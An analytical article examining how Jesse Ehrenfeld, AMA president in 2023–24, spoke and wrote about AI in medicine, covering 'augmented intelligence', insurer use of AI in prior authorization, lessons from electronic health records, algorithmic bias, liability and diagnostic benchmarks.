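# Jesse Ehrenfeld's speeches, columns and keynotes on AI as president of the American Medical Association

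## What Ehrenfeld's formal addresses say about AI

Jesse M. Ehrenfeld is an American anesthesiologist and clinical informatician (a physician who specialises in how medicine uses data and computers). From June 2023 to June 2024 he was president of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of physicians in the United States. His term began some months after the release of ChatGPT, and he spoke about AI in medicine throughout it, mostly in conference keynotes, interviews and signed columns. His formal addresses barely discuss AI. The four main ones take about 55 minutes to read, by the AMA's estimates, and two sentences in them mention AI by name.

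Lack of knowledge does not explain this. At Vanderbilt University, Ehrenfeld was associate director of a research division in which physicians, engineers and software developers worked on informatics for anesthesia and surgery, according to AIMed's *Dr Jesse Ehrenfeld*. He has also researched how information technology can make surgery safer and edited the *Journal of Medical Systems*, according to the Alliance for Health Policy's *Leading the Charge*. He told the trade magazine TechNation that he is board-certified in informatics, and he co-chaired the AI standards committee of AAMI, an association for medical device technology. He joined the AMA's Board of Trustees in 2014, chaired it from 2019 to 2020 and later became the association's 178th president, the first openly gay person to hold the post, as Morse reported in *AMA agrees to develop principles on the benefits and consequences of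 AI-generated*. By then he was a professor at the Medical College of Wisconsin, where he still saw patients.

The president of the AMA speaks for the organisation, but the House of Delegates, in which some 190 state and specialty societies take part, sets its policy. The House meets each June and November and can adopt, amend or rescind policy at any meeting, according to the AMA's *Proceedings of the American Medical Association House of Delegates* (2019). As a result, James Madara, then the AMA's chief executive, had learned to answer a question about a health issue with "AMA policy states X and Y", as he said in *James L. Madara, MD, address at the 2023 Annual Meeting* (2023).

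Ehrenfeld also attributed positions to AMA policy. When asked at a public event whether states should license medical graduates who had not found a residency place, he began, "The AMA has clear policy on this" (Medical Economics, *Perspectives on burnout, trust, hope in medicine from the president of the AMA*, 2023). In his farewell speech, he spoke of sharing a vision "as dictated by the policies of this House" (*Immediate Past President Jesse M. Ehrenfeld, MD, MPH, address at the 2024 Annual Meeting*, 2024). His interviews mix the AMA's positions with his own. In TechNation, he described what "we" have urged regulators to do and also said "I'm an optimist", and the AMA ended his exit interview with a notice that the participants' views need not be its own. Most of what he said publicly about AI is mixed in this way, so readers often have to work out whether a sentence states the AMA's position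 or his.

### The term "augmented intelligence"

The AMA usually takes "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence". The phrase reflects the view that software should assist and a human should make the decision. The AMA was already using it when it announced its first AI policy, which its House of Delegates passed in June 2018. In that policy, the AMA committed to help set priorities for AI in health care and to involve practising physicians in its design, validation and use. It would promote tools that are transparent, reproducible, clinically validated, protective of privacy and checked for bias. It would also encourage education about AI, explore legal questions such as liability, and press for oversight by government and the profession.

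The announcement quoted Ehrenfeld, then a board member, as saying that AI combined with "an irreplaceable human clinician" can deliver better care than either could alone. It cited no study to support this claim about outcomes. Ehrenfeld also compared learning to work with AI to learning to work with electronic health records (EHRs), the computer systems that hold patients' charts. That comparison could also count against AI, since the same announcement named EHRs as a major source of physicians' dissatisfaction.

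As board chair, he told an AMA meeting on state advocacy that machines in health care work "in concert" with physicians and under their guidance, Robeznieks reported in *Why health care AI can't replace medicine's human component*. He said the lesson of genomics and electronic health records was that regulation, liability, payment and training should be settled before physicians are expected to fit a new technology into their work. He also worried that a badly validated algorithm, unlike a badly designed airplane that crashes in plain view, could spread hidden bias through the health system and harm "millions of lives before anybody notices".

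One of the panelists at that event, Michael Abramoff, had developed IDx-DR, a device that doesn't fit easily under the term "augmented intelligence." It examines patients for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and was the first AI product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared to make such a diagnosis on its own, with no specialist checking the result. A primary care physician still uses the device and acts on what it finds. The AMA had allowed for such systems in its policy, which was that developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability when the system fails or misdiagnoses. "Augmented intelligence" is therefore better read as a rule for how medicine ought to use AI than as a description of every tool on the market.

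Ehrenfeld stated the rule most definitely in his exit interview in June 2024, saying that where AI contributes to a clinical decision, a person must be able to intervene while the decision is being made, to prevent harm. He remembered "a lot of blank looks" when he began distinguishing "augmented" from "artificial" intelligence five to eight years earlier, and said he had sometimes felt he was banging his head against a wall. By 2024, he said, lawmakers, regulators and people in industry had started to say "augmented intelligence" in meetings with him. This is his own recollection, and they may well have been repeating his term because he was in the room. The AMA's own usage has stayed mixed. Its news service still wrote "augmented intelligence (AI)" in an AMA report of December 2025, but an AMA release on a speech by John Whyte, Madara's successor, uses "artificial intelligence". Ehrenfeld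 did not use "augmented intelligence" in any of his four main addresses.

### The inaugural and the votes of June 2023

Ehrenfeld took office on 13 June 2023, according to The ASCO Post's *Jesse M. Ehrenfeld, MD, MPH, Inaugurated as President of the AMA* (2023). The speeches by the new president, the outgoing president and the chief executive set the tone of an Annual Meeting, according to the AMA's *ICYMI* (2023).

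*President Jesse M. Ehrenfeld, MD, MPH, inauguration address, 2023 Annual Meeting* (2023) is mainly about health equity. Ehrenfeld opened with his son Ethan, who was born ten weeks early and needed a blood transfusion at a few weeks old. Neither Ehrenfeld nor his husband could give blood, because the rules then excluded gay men. He next discussed infant deaths in Milwaukee, where he lives, citing 3 per 1,000 births in white families and 18 per 1,000 in Black families. He also spoke about Medicare payment, burnout, and a medical school classmate, an emergency physician who had died by suicide after working through the pandemic.

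AI comes up once, in a passage on medicine "at a crossroads". Ehrenfeld contrasted new technologies and treatments with falling life expectancy, rising maternal mortality and drug shortages. Among the advances, he said "we're only just beginning to see the promise of A.I.", which could transform medicine. He mentioned no risks of AI, set no conditions on it and made no requests about it. Later, in a list of the AMA's duties, he said that human connection must stay "at the center of our increasingly digitized world", and that when he is sick he wants someone who actually cares about him. He did not link this to AI, and it applies just as well to a physician who types through an appointment. Healthcare Innovation's *New AMA President Ehrenfeld Stresses Health Equity Mission* (2023) quoted the line on human connection but not the one on AI, and reported the AMA's new AI policy separately.

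That policy was one of two on AI that the delegates adopted at the same meeting, and both were far more specific than anything in the speech. One concerned prior authorization, an insurer's requirement that it approve a treatment before it will pay. Seven national specialty societies brought the resolution, according to the AMA's *Oversight needed on payers' use of AI in prior authorization*. Their main evidence was a ProPublica investigation of the insurer Cigna, which found that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through a review process that used AI, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The delegates wanted regulators to oversee such systems more closely. The AMA said insurers should base decisions on clinical criteria, use reviewers who have expertise in the service at issue and no incentive to deny care, and have a person examine the patient's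 records before any denial.

The other vote dealt with medical advice from chatbots and similar tools. Delegates merged three resolutions into one, according to the AMA's *Educate patients about misleading AI-generated medical advice*. Healthcare Brew's *AMA adopts proposal to protect patients from false and misleading AI-generated medical advice* (2023) reports that they adopted it on a Tuesday, so the vote fell on the day of the inauguration. The resolution directed the association to develop principles on the benefits and unforeseen consequences of such advice, work with the federal government against false or misleading output, and encourage physicians to talk to patients about the risks. The AMA did not quote Ehrenfeld in its announcement of either measure. It quoted the trustee Alexander Ding on this one and another board member, Marilyn Heine, on the one about insurers.

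Ehrenfeld explained the insurer policy later, in the TechNation interview. He said physicians worried that insurers increasingly relied on AI to decide on authorizations and claims, and that careless use would lead to improper denials and keep patients from needed care. The proposed remedy was a fair process based on clinical criteria that "keeps humans in the loop". This puts "augmented intelligence" into practice by having a qualified person review the record before a denial. The AMA supported automation as a way to speed up approvals, and neither it nor Ehrenfeld objected to automation as such. In his exit interview, he counted a federal rule requiring electronic prior authorization among the three big wins of his year.

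In the rest of the TechNation conversation, he discussed topics that he left out of all four addresses. He backed a proposed federal rule that would make EHR vendors tell physicians about the AI built into their systems, including how well it works, what its limits are and how its makers dealt with bias. He objected to proposals that would make the physician solely liable for an algorithm's output. He also said the most exciting use of tools such as ChatGPT was to "detether physicians from their computers" by taking over administrative work, rather than to replace clinical judgement.

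### From the Press Club to the farewell

On 25 October 2023 Ehrenfeld spoke at the National Press Club in Washington about the shortage of physicians. The prepared text, *Jesse M. Ehrenfeld, MD, MPH: 5-step solution to address physician shortage* (2023), has nothing on AI. The five steps were:

- Medicare payments that rise with the cost of running a practice
- less prior authorization
- bills on residency places, student loans and visas for foreign-trained doctors
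- an end to laws that criminalise accepted care
- licensing forms that do not punish physicians for having sought help with their mental health

Ehrenfeld told the audience that physicians spend about two hours on paperwork for every hour with patients. In TechNation, he had recommended AI for this problem, yet the text of his address does not mention AI.

AI did come up at the event. The AMA's press digest for October 2023 includes a MedPage Today story from the same day, in which Ehrenfeld said at the Press Club that AI, used for the right purposes, could ease the burdens the shortage creates. He probably said this in answer to a question. The National Press Club's *AMA president Ehrenfeld to address looming physician shortage, Oct. 25* had announced a moderated question session after the speech, and Medical Economics printed only an edited selection of the answers, none of them about AI.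 The same digest includes a New York Times interview published five days after the speech, in which he said that physicians would need "some confidence that these tools work" before they paid for them and used them.

Ehrenfeld's prepared texts are good evidence of what he chose to tell delegates and the press when he had a script and a quarter of an hour, but a poor guide to how much he talked about AI. A week after his inaugural address, he was already discussing it in an interview that the AMA published as *AI in health care, ending physician burnout & more*.

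Ehrenfeld gave his one Interim Meeting address as president on 11 November 2023, the same month the AMA released its principles for AI. The text, *Jesse M. Ehrenfeld, MD, MPH, address at the 2023 Interim Meeting* (2023), does not mention AI. Its main subject was Medicare's payments to physicians, which he said had fallen 26 percent since 2001 after inflation, and he had the delegates scan a code with their phones and write to Congress on the spot. He then went through the AMA's Recovery Plan for America's Physicians, whose five parts are Medicare reform, limits on what nonphysicians may do, telehealth, prior authorization and burnout. The AMA had drawn up the plan in 2022 without a part on AI, which largely explains why he did not discuss it. But he also spoke about prior authorization without mentioning that the same assembly had voted in June on insurers' use of AI in that process.

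Other AMA leaders said little more about AI on such occasions. Madara, who spoke after Ehrenfeld that evening, mentioned its "continued emergence" in one clause, in *James L. Madara, MD, address at the 2023 Interim Meeting* (2023). Four years earlier, president Patrice Harris also gave AI one clause, according to the AMA's *Call to Order and Miscellaneous Business* (2019). Madara spoke about it at greater length at that meeting. He recalled counting blood cells with a hand clicker as a medical student, and argued that new machines replace tasks, not jobs.

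Ehrenfeld's farewell address in June 2024 contains the second of the two sentences about AI in his formal addresses: "We're defining the guardrails for safe and effective health AI and innovation." Just before that, he said the AMA advocates patient-centered design in new technology. Earlier in the speech, he promised to "keynote one more conference" if it helped innovators understand what physicians need. Most of the address was about Medicare payment, prior authorization, insurers' coverage of mental health care, burnout and discrimination.

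At that same meeting, the House could not agree on what the guardrails should be. Delegates considered a trustees' report on disclosure, liability, privacy and cybersecurity, a resolution on insurers' use of AI, and another that would have made "augmented intelligence" the preferred term. The Hospitalist reported that members largely applauded the aims but disputed what counts as an AI-powered service and whether every tool needs such controls. Christopher Libby, an emergency physician and informatician, doubted that clinicians could disclose their use of AI to patients, and asked how many people in the room could tell when their own EHR was running an algorithm. His question also matters for Ehrenfeld's rule, because a physician can hardly step in on a decision without knowing that software is helping to make it. The delegates postponed the matter until November.

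## What he told technology audiences AI should and should not do

Ehrenfeld made his case about AI mainly at technology conferences and in interviews. He set out most of it in June 2023, days before he became president, at the AIMed Global Summit in San Diego, a conference on AI in medicine. He spent the next year repeating and adjusting it for other audiences. The summit drew about 1,500 executives, clinicians, researchers and vendors, according to *AIMed Global Summit Puts Augmented Intelligence in the Spotlight* (Wicklund, 2023).

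### Electronic health records as a warning

At AIMed, Ehrenfeld began with a recent patient whose electronic health record lacked a crucial piece of information, which came out only in conversation before surgery, Taschetta-Millane (2023) reported in the trade magazine Imaging Technology News. More than a decade earlier, the federal government had spent heavily to get physicians to adopt electronic records. Ehrenfeld said the rollout was "clumsy" and the systems still fell short in many places. He called them "a cautionary tale" because, despite good intentions, physicians had little direct say in the design. He said makers of AI should therefore involve clinicians from the start, "not as an afterthought".

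He made the argument most fully in 2024, at a Stanford symposium on responsible AI in health. Robeznieks reports in *In the push for AI in health care, avoid EHR rollout mistakes* that Ehrenfeld said EHRs had been the main cause of physician dissatisfaction until prior authorization overtook them. Ehrenfeld had recently watched a surgery resident help an 81-year-old patient sit up and lean over her gurney to complete a consent form on a wheeled computer, when a signature pad would have been much easier. He blamed such failures on leaving physicians out of the design, development and deployment of the systems.

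That is probably only part of the explanation. By his own account, subsidies also drove the rollout, so vendors could sell systems that their users disliked. The consent form looks like a bad purchasing decision that a nurse could have caught as easily as a physician. Wicklund's report of the AIMed talk attributes the "horror stories" about EHRs to clinicians who were not ready or willing to adopt them, which is nearly the opposite explanation.

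Mark Sendak, a physician who leads data science work at Duke University's health innovation institute, drew another lesson from the same history. He spoke on a panel that Ehrenfeld moderated in March 2024 at South by Southwest (SXSW), a technology, film and music festival in Austin. In the AMA's recording of the panel, *AI, health care and the strange future of medicine* (2024), Sendak recalled that huge EHR contracts had discouraged health systems from developing their own tools. He saw the same thing happening with AI, as people assumed that the large vendors could do everything. Adding more physicians to a vendor's design team would not solve that problem.

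### Four questions about a new tool

Ehrenfeld turned the lesson of the EHR into four questions that physicians ask about any new tool. He used them at AIMed, at Stanford and in his December 2023 keynote to HIMSS, a health information technology society. He explained them one by one at a Washington forum on device regulation, as reported by Lubell, in *As health care AI advances rapidly, what role for regulators?*:

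- Does it work? Physicians need clinical evidence, as they do for a drug, to weigh the risks and benefits.
- Will insurance cover it?
- Who is accountable if something goes wrong, including a data breach?
- Will it work in my practice? If it improves neither outcomes nor efficiency, he said, "why bother?"

Two of the four questions are about the physician's income and legal exposure. At AIMed he added others, such as whether the tool fills a real gap in care and whether it improves health equity.

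*Doctors have a few simple AI asks* (Payne, Schumaker and colleagues, 2023) reports that Ehrenfeld said at HIMSS that adoption depended on good answers to the four questions. Physicians started using AI without waiting for those answers. The share who used some type of AI tool in practice rose from 38 percent in 2023 to 66 percent in 2024, according to a survey the AMA reported, while Ehrenfeld was still describing liability as unsettled. But the survey counted any AI tool, and physicians may be quicker to try one that drafts a letter than one that reads a scan.

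The question about "my practice" treats the practice as fixed, and Sendak objected to that on the SXSW panel. At Duke, algorithms flag patients at high risk of sepsis or cardiac deterioration, and a team goes to see them before there is an emergency. To make that work, the hospital had to change people's roles and how they communicated. A tool like this would fail on Ehrenfeld's fourth question until someone reorganised the practice. Another panelist, Claire Novorol, gave an example that supports Ehrenfeld. Her company, Ada Health, first built diagnostic software for doctors, but primary care physicians had no time to enter the same information twice, so Ada rebuilt the product to let patients answer the questions before the appointment.

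### Managing the risk of software that learns

Ehrenfeld also told the AIMed audience how AI differs from older medical devices. He drew on a 2020 white paper by BSI, the British standards body, and AAMI. AI systems learn, so their behaviour can change as they accumulate data. They have some autonomy, and can alter their outputs without a clinician's oversight. Their reasons are also hard to follow, even for a well-trained clinician. (Taschetta-Millane's report calls this last issue "ethics applicability", possibly a mishearing of "explicability".)

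All of this complicates the usual way of managing a device's risks. The general standard, ISO 14971, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The manufacturer starts from the device's intended use and foreseeable misuse, lists the ways the device could hurt someone, estimates the risk of each, and compares the estimates with limits it set beforehand. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer changes the design where it can, adds a safeguard such as an alarm where it cannot, and relies on warnings and training only as a last resort. It then weighs the remaining risk against the benefit and keeps collecting information about problems once the device is in use.

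Suppose the device is software that screens retinal photographs for eye disease. A patient whose disease is missed could lose their sight, so the maker estimates how often the software misses a case. If the software keeps learning, that estimate may go out of date. If no clinician checks its results, a common safeguard is gone. If nobody can work out why it missed a case, the maker will struggle to fix the design.

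The risk standard ISO 14971 applies to all medical devices. AAMI and BSI wrote separate guidance on applying it to machine learning, which Ehrenfeld told the audience the FDA had recognised. In the published quotation, however, he calls ISO 14971 itself "a standard around artificial intelligence and machine learning". He had worked closely on the subject, so this is more likely a slip or a transcription error than a misunderstanding. A reader who took it literally would think that AI had its own risk standard, but the guidance adapts a process that manufacturers already had to know.

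A manufacturer's risk file also covers only part of the problem. After the SXSW panel, Ehrenfeld described how software he had built and deployed himself failed when a laboratory system changed the label on a glucose value. The change "broke everything we built", and nobody noticed for three weeks. When another institution where he worked switched EHR vendors, it found thousands of uncatalogued rules running in the background. He told Fierce Healthcare, in *'Things get built and forgotten about'*, that companies often cannot control the conditions in which hospitals use their tools, and that finding out how a tool performs takes almost as many resources as deploying it. This account is one of his most useful contributions because it is specific and draws on his own mistakes. It also suggests adding a fifth question to his list, about who will notice when the tool stops working.

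### "Copilot" and the limits of diagnosis

In July 2023 Ehrenfeld told Politico that AI "will never replace physicians" but that "physicians who use AI will replace those who don't", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘Physicians who use AI will replace those who don’t,’ AMA chief says*. He repeated the second half of this line, his best known on AI, in a December interview before the HIMSS keynote.

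The line works better as encouragement than as a forecast. Ehrenfeld told the SXSW audience that patients wait an average of 49 days for a routine appointment, and that there are too few doctors and nurses to meet demand. Given that shortage, a physician who avoids AI is unlikely to lose her patients to one who uses it. "Never" is also hard to defend for particular tasks. In the same Politico interview, he praised an AI tool that scans for diabetic retinopathy and could be used in a primary care office or a pharmacy, where it would take over a reading that a specialist might otherwise do. Madara's 2019 version of the argument, that machines replace tasks and not jobs, fits this example better.

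In *ChatGPT, AI in health care and the future of medicine*, an AMA interview from his presidency, Ehrenfeld said that even the most advanced algorithms "still can't diagnose and treat diseases" and that trying to make them do so was "the wrong approach". He said they were too narrow to substitute for a clinician's judgement, and that AI should be "a copilot but not an autopilot" in diagnosis.

Taken literally, the claim about diagnosis was already false, because the device IDx-DR could diagnose retinopathy. He may have meant that no AI could diagnose in every area of medicine. In the same interview he acknowledged that algorithms were good at "a very narrow clinical question", which fairly describes retinopathy screening.

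Later evidence also goes against the broader claim. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced a benchmark in which a doctor or an AI system questions a simulated patient and orders tests before making a diagnosis. Physicians with a median of 12 years' experience diagnosed 20 percent of the cases correctly. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, got 78.6 percent right, though its costs were $7,850 per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians.

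In October 2026 Microsoft published a larger comparison in *Science*, and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, has several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, who propose diagnoses, argue about them and weigh the value of each test against its cost. Microsoft tried it on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report. These were the results:

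| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The emergency cases matter more for Ehrenfeld's argument. Medical journals choose cases because they are unusual, and a system could do very well on those but be mediocre on ordinary ones. A lead of 33 percentage points on the emergency cases, which are more typical, makes that hard to believe.

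The comparison favoured the machine in one respect, because the physicians were generalists working alone. Specialists or teams usually handle cases as hard as the journal's, according to the Ukrainian report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026). The study therefore doesn't show whether the system would beat a good hospital team. Сизов also noted that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with Microsoft's panel adding to it, so other developers could probably get similar results. The simulation did not establish whether patients would do better, according to *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026). Microsoft has arranged to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

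In a 2023 interview, Ehrenfeld made a better argument about AI's limits than "can't diagnose". He said ChatGPT could pass the US medical licensing exam because the exam is full of textbook cases, which he knew because he writes them. Real patients have emotions and complicated social and psychiatric histories, and they "rarely follow the textbooks". Two people may also come in for the same operation with different ideas of a good outcome, so even a computer that analysed everything would give them "a generic answer".

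The point about textbooks has lost some of its force, because MAI-DxO had to decide what to ask and which tests to order, which an exam question does not require. But it worked from cases somebody had already written up, not with patients who might be frightened or forgetful. The point about goals is stronger, though it concerns treatment more than diagnosis. A patient's hopes may affect whether she should have a risky operation, but not whether she has appendicitis. Software may not have to give generic answers either, since a system that can ask about symptoms can also ask about a patient's wishes. Ehrenfeld offered no evidence that it would handle the answers badly.

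Sendak gave the SXSW audience another reason not to equate good diagnosis with good care. He had taken a relative with sepsis to the hospital that runs the sepsis algorithm he helped build. They still went back to the waiting room for an hour or two and waited for antibiotics, and she ended up in an overflow bed in the children's unit. In August 2026, an opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA* argued that AI would be better than doctors at care as well as diagnosis. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, disagreed. He said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop", and he doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room.

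### Knowing when to step in

Morse's *AMA: AI needs governance policies prior to adoption* reports that even before his HIMSS keynote, Ehrenfeld was asking for physicians to be able to take over from AI, as a pilot must be able to take over from a copilot for safety. His favourite illustration was the Boeing 737 Max, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software pushed the nose down. He told the SXSW audience that the pilots had not known this "AI safety system" existed. He argued that physicians, likewise, should know when a ventilator contains AI.

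The Boeing example fits his argument less well than he suggested. The software followed fixed rules and did not learn. Boeing also told airlines about it after the first crash, about four months before the second, so disclosure alone did not prevent another crash.

He also asked for less at SXSW than he had in July 2023, when he told Politico that to supervise AI he must know it is there, understand its outputs and be able to step in. At SXSW he said clinicians need to know that AI is doing something "even if we don't know what it's doing", so that they can turn it off or intervene. That demand is more realistic, given his remarks at AIMed about software whose reasons are hard to follow. But an anesthesiologist who knows only that the ventilator contains AI has little basis for deciding when to override it.

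Physicians also have to be able to do the job without AI. When Fierce Healthcare asked whether they might lose skills by relying on it, Ehrenfeld said he was not concerned. Power and computer systems fail, he said, and hospitals need to plan for that. But he also wants physicians to catch the software's errors while it is running. That takes skill too, so if AI erodes physicians' skills, it weakens the safeguard he relies on most.

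### Paperwork first

Ehrenfeld was most enthusiastic about AI for administrative work. In the ChatGPT interview, he said the AMA felt strongly that AI should first "unburden physicians" by helping with notes and other paperwork. He said half of physicians reported burnout and one in five planned to leave medicine within two years. O'Reilly reports in *What's needed to build physician trust in health care AI* that, at the CES technology show in January 2024, Ehrenfeld said his big hope was that AI would relieve burnout, and that he worried about bias and trust.

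He said that most physicians who used AI were already using it this way. At Stanford he called their uses "unsexy back-end office stuff": supply chains, scheduling and fights with insurers over prior authorization. The AMA's own delegates had complained in June 2023 that insurers were using AI too, so faster appeals may save physicians less time than they seem to if denials also come faster.

The strongest case for using AI on paperwork first is that physicians have a lot of it and mistakes in it are usually easier to correct. Notes are a partial exception, because physicians rely on earlier notes when they treat patients. A story Ehrenfeld told at SXSW shows how much can depend on one note. As he was leaving a patient's room before her surgery, she mentioned that she did not want a repeat of "last time", when her heart had stopped in the recovery room. He went back to the record and found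 the cardiac arrest in a nursing note, where he would never have thought to look. He wanted AI to bring such facts to physicians' attention. An AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note, could make them easier or harder to find, depending on how accurate it is and how carefully the physician checks the draft.

A good trial of whether scribes save time would randomly assign some physicians to use a scribe and others to write notes as usual, then compare the minutes they spent on notes and their scores on a burnout questionnaire. Ehrenfeld cited no such trial at SXSW or in the ChatGPT interview, where he said only that practices using such technologies had seen "really impressive results". The evidence on the SXSW panel came from Alex Stinard, an emergency physician in Florida who was helping to develop scribes. He said it was the first year in about 20 years of practice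 that he had spent less time at the computer, and that colleagues were texting him to ask when they would get the tool. Their enthusiasm is a good sign, but physicians had also expected a lot from EHRs.

Ehrenfeld had an interest here too, which he disclosed at the start of the panel. He and Stinard both advised Augmedix, a publicly traded scribe company, on AI. He also consulted for Masimo, a medical device maker, and advised a health data startup. As a practising physician, he had plenty of reason to hold his view of paperwork, and these ties don't make it wrong. But he was recommending a type of product while advising a company that sold it, so his endorsement should count for less than a trial would.

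He did not always keep to the order he recommended. At SXSW he also described an AMA pilot in which AI looks through a physician's scheduled patients for unusual conditions and supplies short pieces of relevant medical knowledge. He said that about ten minutes a week with the tool was already "changing clinical decisions", but did not say whether the new decisions were better.

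## Bias, liability and trust in his columns

Ehrenfeld wrote most directly about who may be liable when an AI tool worsens a physician's decision and causes harm in *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, a column for the AMA's website. The column is undated, but he refers in it to a "recently issued" federal nondiscrimination rule and to AMA principles from "last fall". The rule came out in spring 2024 and the principles in November 2023, so he probably wrote the column between May and December 2024. His byline calls him immediate past president, which he became in June 2024, though the AMA may have updated that line later.

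His other main piece is an editorial, *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine & ChatGPT*, which he wrote with Anthony DiGiorgio, a neurosurgeon at the University of California, San Francisco. It appeared in March 2023 in the *Journal of Medical Systems*, which Ehrenfeld edited. He was still the AMA's president-elect then, and the AMA's *Why generative AI like ChatGPT cannot replace physicians* identifies him as such. He seems to have published no op-ed about AI in an outside newspaper or magazine, so the general public probably encountered his views mainly through interviews.

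### What he thinks trust depends on

Ehrenfeld began the column by recalling that physicians had been fooled before by digital tools promoted as revolutionary, and he expected them to be suspicious of AI too. He argued that doctors and patients must trust AI before it can relieve physicians of tedious work, and that this trust requires "the right regulatory environment".

He supported this with surveys. Seventy percent of physicians in an AMA survey saw potential for AI to support diagnosis and make work more efficient, but four in ten were equally excited and concerned. O'Reilly reported that more than 90 percent wanted clear information on matters such as how a tool reaches its decisions, how well it performs and how its makers manage bias. In the AMA interview on ChatGPT, Ehrenfeld cited a 2023 Pew poll in which 60 percent of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own provider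 relied on AI for things like diagnosing disease.

These surveys show that people had doubts about AI in 2023, but Ehrenfeld offered no evidence, from the surveys or elsewhere, that new laws would remove those doubts. Trust in a tool is also only worth having if the tool works. He put this better at CES, where he said that safe and reliable products allow companies to earn trust.

Ehrenfeld's view of regulation had shifted somewhat since the editorial. In 2023 he and DiGiorgio wanted a competitive market, flexibility from the FDA and lighter oversight for AI that only improves physicians' workflow. They suggested that insurers use AI to improve prior authorization, for example by tracking which surgeons consistently had good reasons to operate. Three months later the AMA's delegates asked for closer oversight of insurers' AI. In the column, Ehrenfeld wanted the law to require transparency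 "where possible".

The two positions are compatible, since both call for more scrutiny where AI affects patients more directly. The difference in tone may be partly due to DiGiorgio, who had research funding from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. It may also reflect Ehrenfeld's new job, because in the column he was explaining the AMA's policy. But Ehrenfeld later repeated parts of the editorial almost word for word in the ChatGPT interview, including the claim about diagnosis.

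### How unequal care gets into software

Ehrenfeld and DiGiorgio wrote that most large medical data sets contain little more than basic demographic information and diagnosis codes, the standard labels clinicians enter for billing and records. They wrote that researchers were only beginning to appreciate the value of data on patients' social circumstances. Algorithms that learn from incomplete data could therefore harm people and perpetuate existing disparities.

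For example, software that predicts which patients will return to hospital might have data showing that two patients are the same age and have the same diagnoses, but not that one of them has no way of getting to a pharmacy. It would give both the same score and underestimate the risk for the patient who needs more help. A patient who rarely sees a doctor because of poor access to care also has fewer diagnoses on file, so the software may rate that patient as healthier than they are.

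A similar problem has occurred with software that used past spending on a patient's care to predict the patient's future needs. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) noted in its nondiscrimination rule that the software under-represented Black patients compared with white patients (Federal Register, 2024). Spending is a poor measure of need if some people get less care than they need.

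A high average can also hide the effects of skewed data. Suppose a tool is right for 95 percent of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the test data, and for 70 percent of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 92.5 percent, which looks excellent. A hospital that mostly treats the second group would find the tool much less accurate than it expected.

Ehrenfeld's best example of bias is the pulse oximeter, a non-AI device that clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. In a talk to psychiatrists, he used it as a warning of what AI might do, according to the summary in the American Psychiatric Association's *Securing the Digital Future*. In one study that HHS cited, oximeters more often overestimated oxygen levels in patients from racial and ethnic minorities, and clinicians were slower to recognise that Black patients needed treatment for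 COVID-19.

An AI tool that learns from oximeter readings would reproduce this error. Including more Black patients in the training data would not fix it, because their readings would be wrong too. Testers would also miss the problem if they used the same readings to judge whether the tool was right. To catch it, they would have to compare the readings with oxygen levels from blood samples.

Sometimes designers deliberately introduce bias because they believe it makes the tool more accurate. Ehrenfeld and DiGiorgio's one citation on disparities was a *Nature* article about an algorithm that might be delaying care for a million Black people. The algorithm was an equation that estimated kidney function from a waste product in the blood and adjusted the result for race. According to HHS's proposed rule in the Federal Register (2022), the adjustment made Black patients' kidneys appear 16 percent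 healthier than white patients'. As a result, fewer Black patients got onto transplant lists or saw a kidney specialist, although Black Americans are about four times as likely to have kidney failure. A task force of kidney specialists has since recommended an equation that leaves race out.

At CES, Ehrenfeld proposed to "apply an equity lens from the beginning development stages", which is too vague for a developer to act on. He was more precise in the column, where he asked for disclosure of possible sources of inequity in how developers formulate the problem, what data they put in and how they implement the tool. Including problem formulation is useful because it covers the mistake of predicting spending when the aim was to predict need. More diverse training data would help where a group is missing, but the oximeter and the kidney equation show why developers also need to test results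 separately for each group, against a measure they have good reason to trust.

### A harmful prescription

In the column, Ehrenfeld asked who is responsible if a patient has an adverse reaction to a drug that an AI tool recommended. He listed the physician, the company that owns the algorithm and the people who built and trained it as possibilities. He did not choose between them there, but he had said in the ChatGPT interview that liability should fall on the people "best positioned to mitigate the harm", probably the developer, the implementer or the buyer, and often not the clinician. Economists of law have long made a similar argument, because this rule gives the strongest incentive to whoever can prevent an accident at the lowest cost.

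Under Ehrenfeld's principle, who is liable depends on what went wrong. Suppose an AI tool recommends too high a dose of a blood thinner for patients with weak kidneys, who clear the drug slowly, because the developer trained it on too few of them. A physician prescribes that dose to one of these patients, who then bleeds. The developer could have found the error by checking the results for such patients separately, while the physician saw only a plausible number on a screen. The developer would clearly be liable under the principle, unless it had warned customers not to use the tool for these patients.

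The tool may instead have worked well where it was built and failed at the hospital that bought it, because that hospital's laboratory reports kidney function in a different unit. A developer cannot easily check every customer's laboratory. Ehrenfeld knew the problem firsthand because his own software had failed for three weeks after a laboratory changed a label. The hospital could have caught the error by testing the tool on its own past patients' records before using it on new patients, yet the column's list of candidates does not include the hospital.

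In a small practice, however, the physician may also be the buyer. If she owns the practice, chooses the software and skips the testing, she is the person best placed to prevent the harm. Ehrenfeld's principle then makes her liable, although he was not campaigning for that result.

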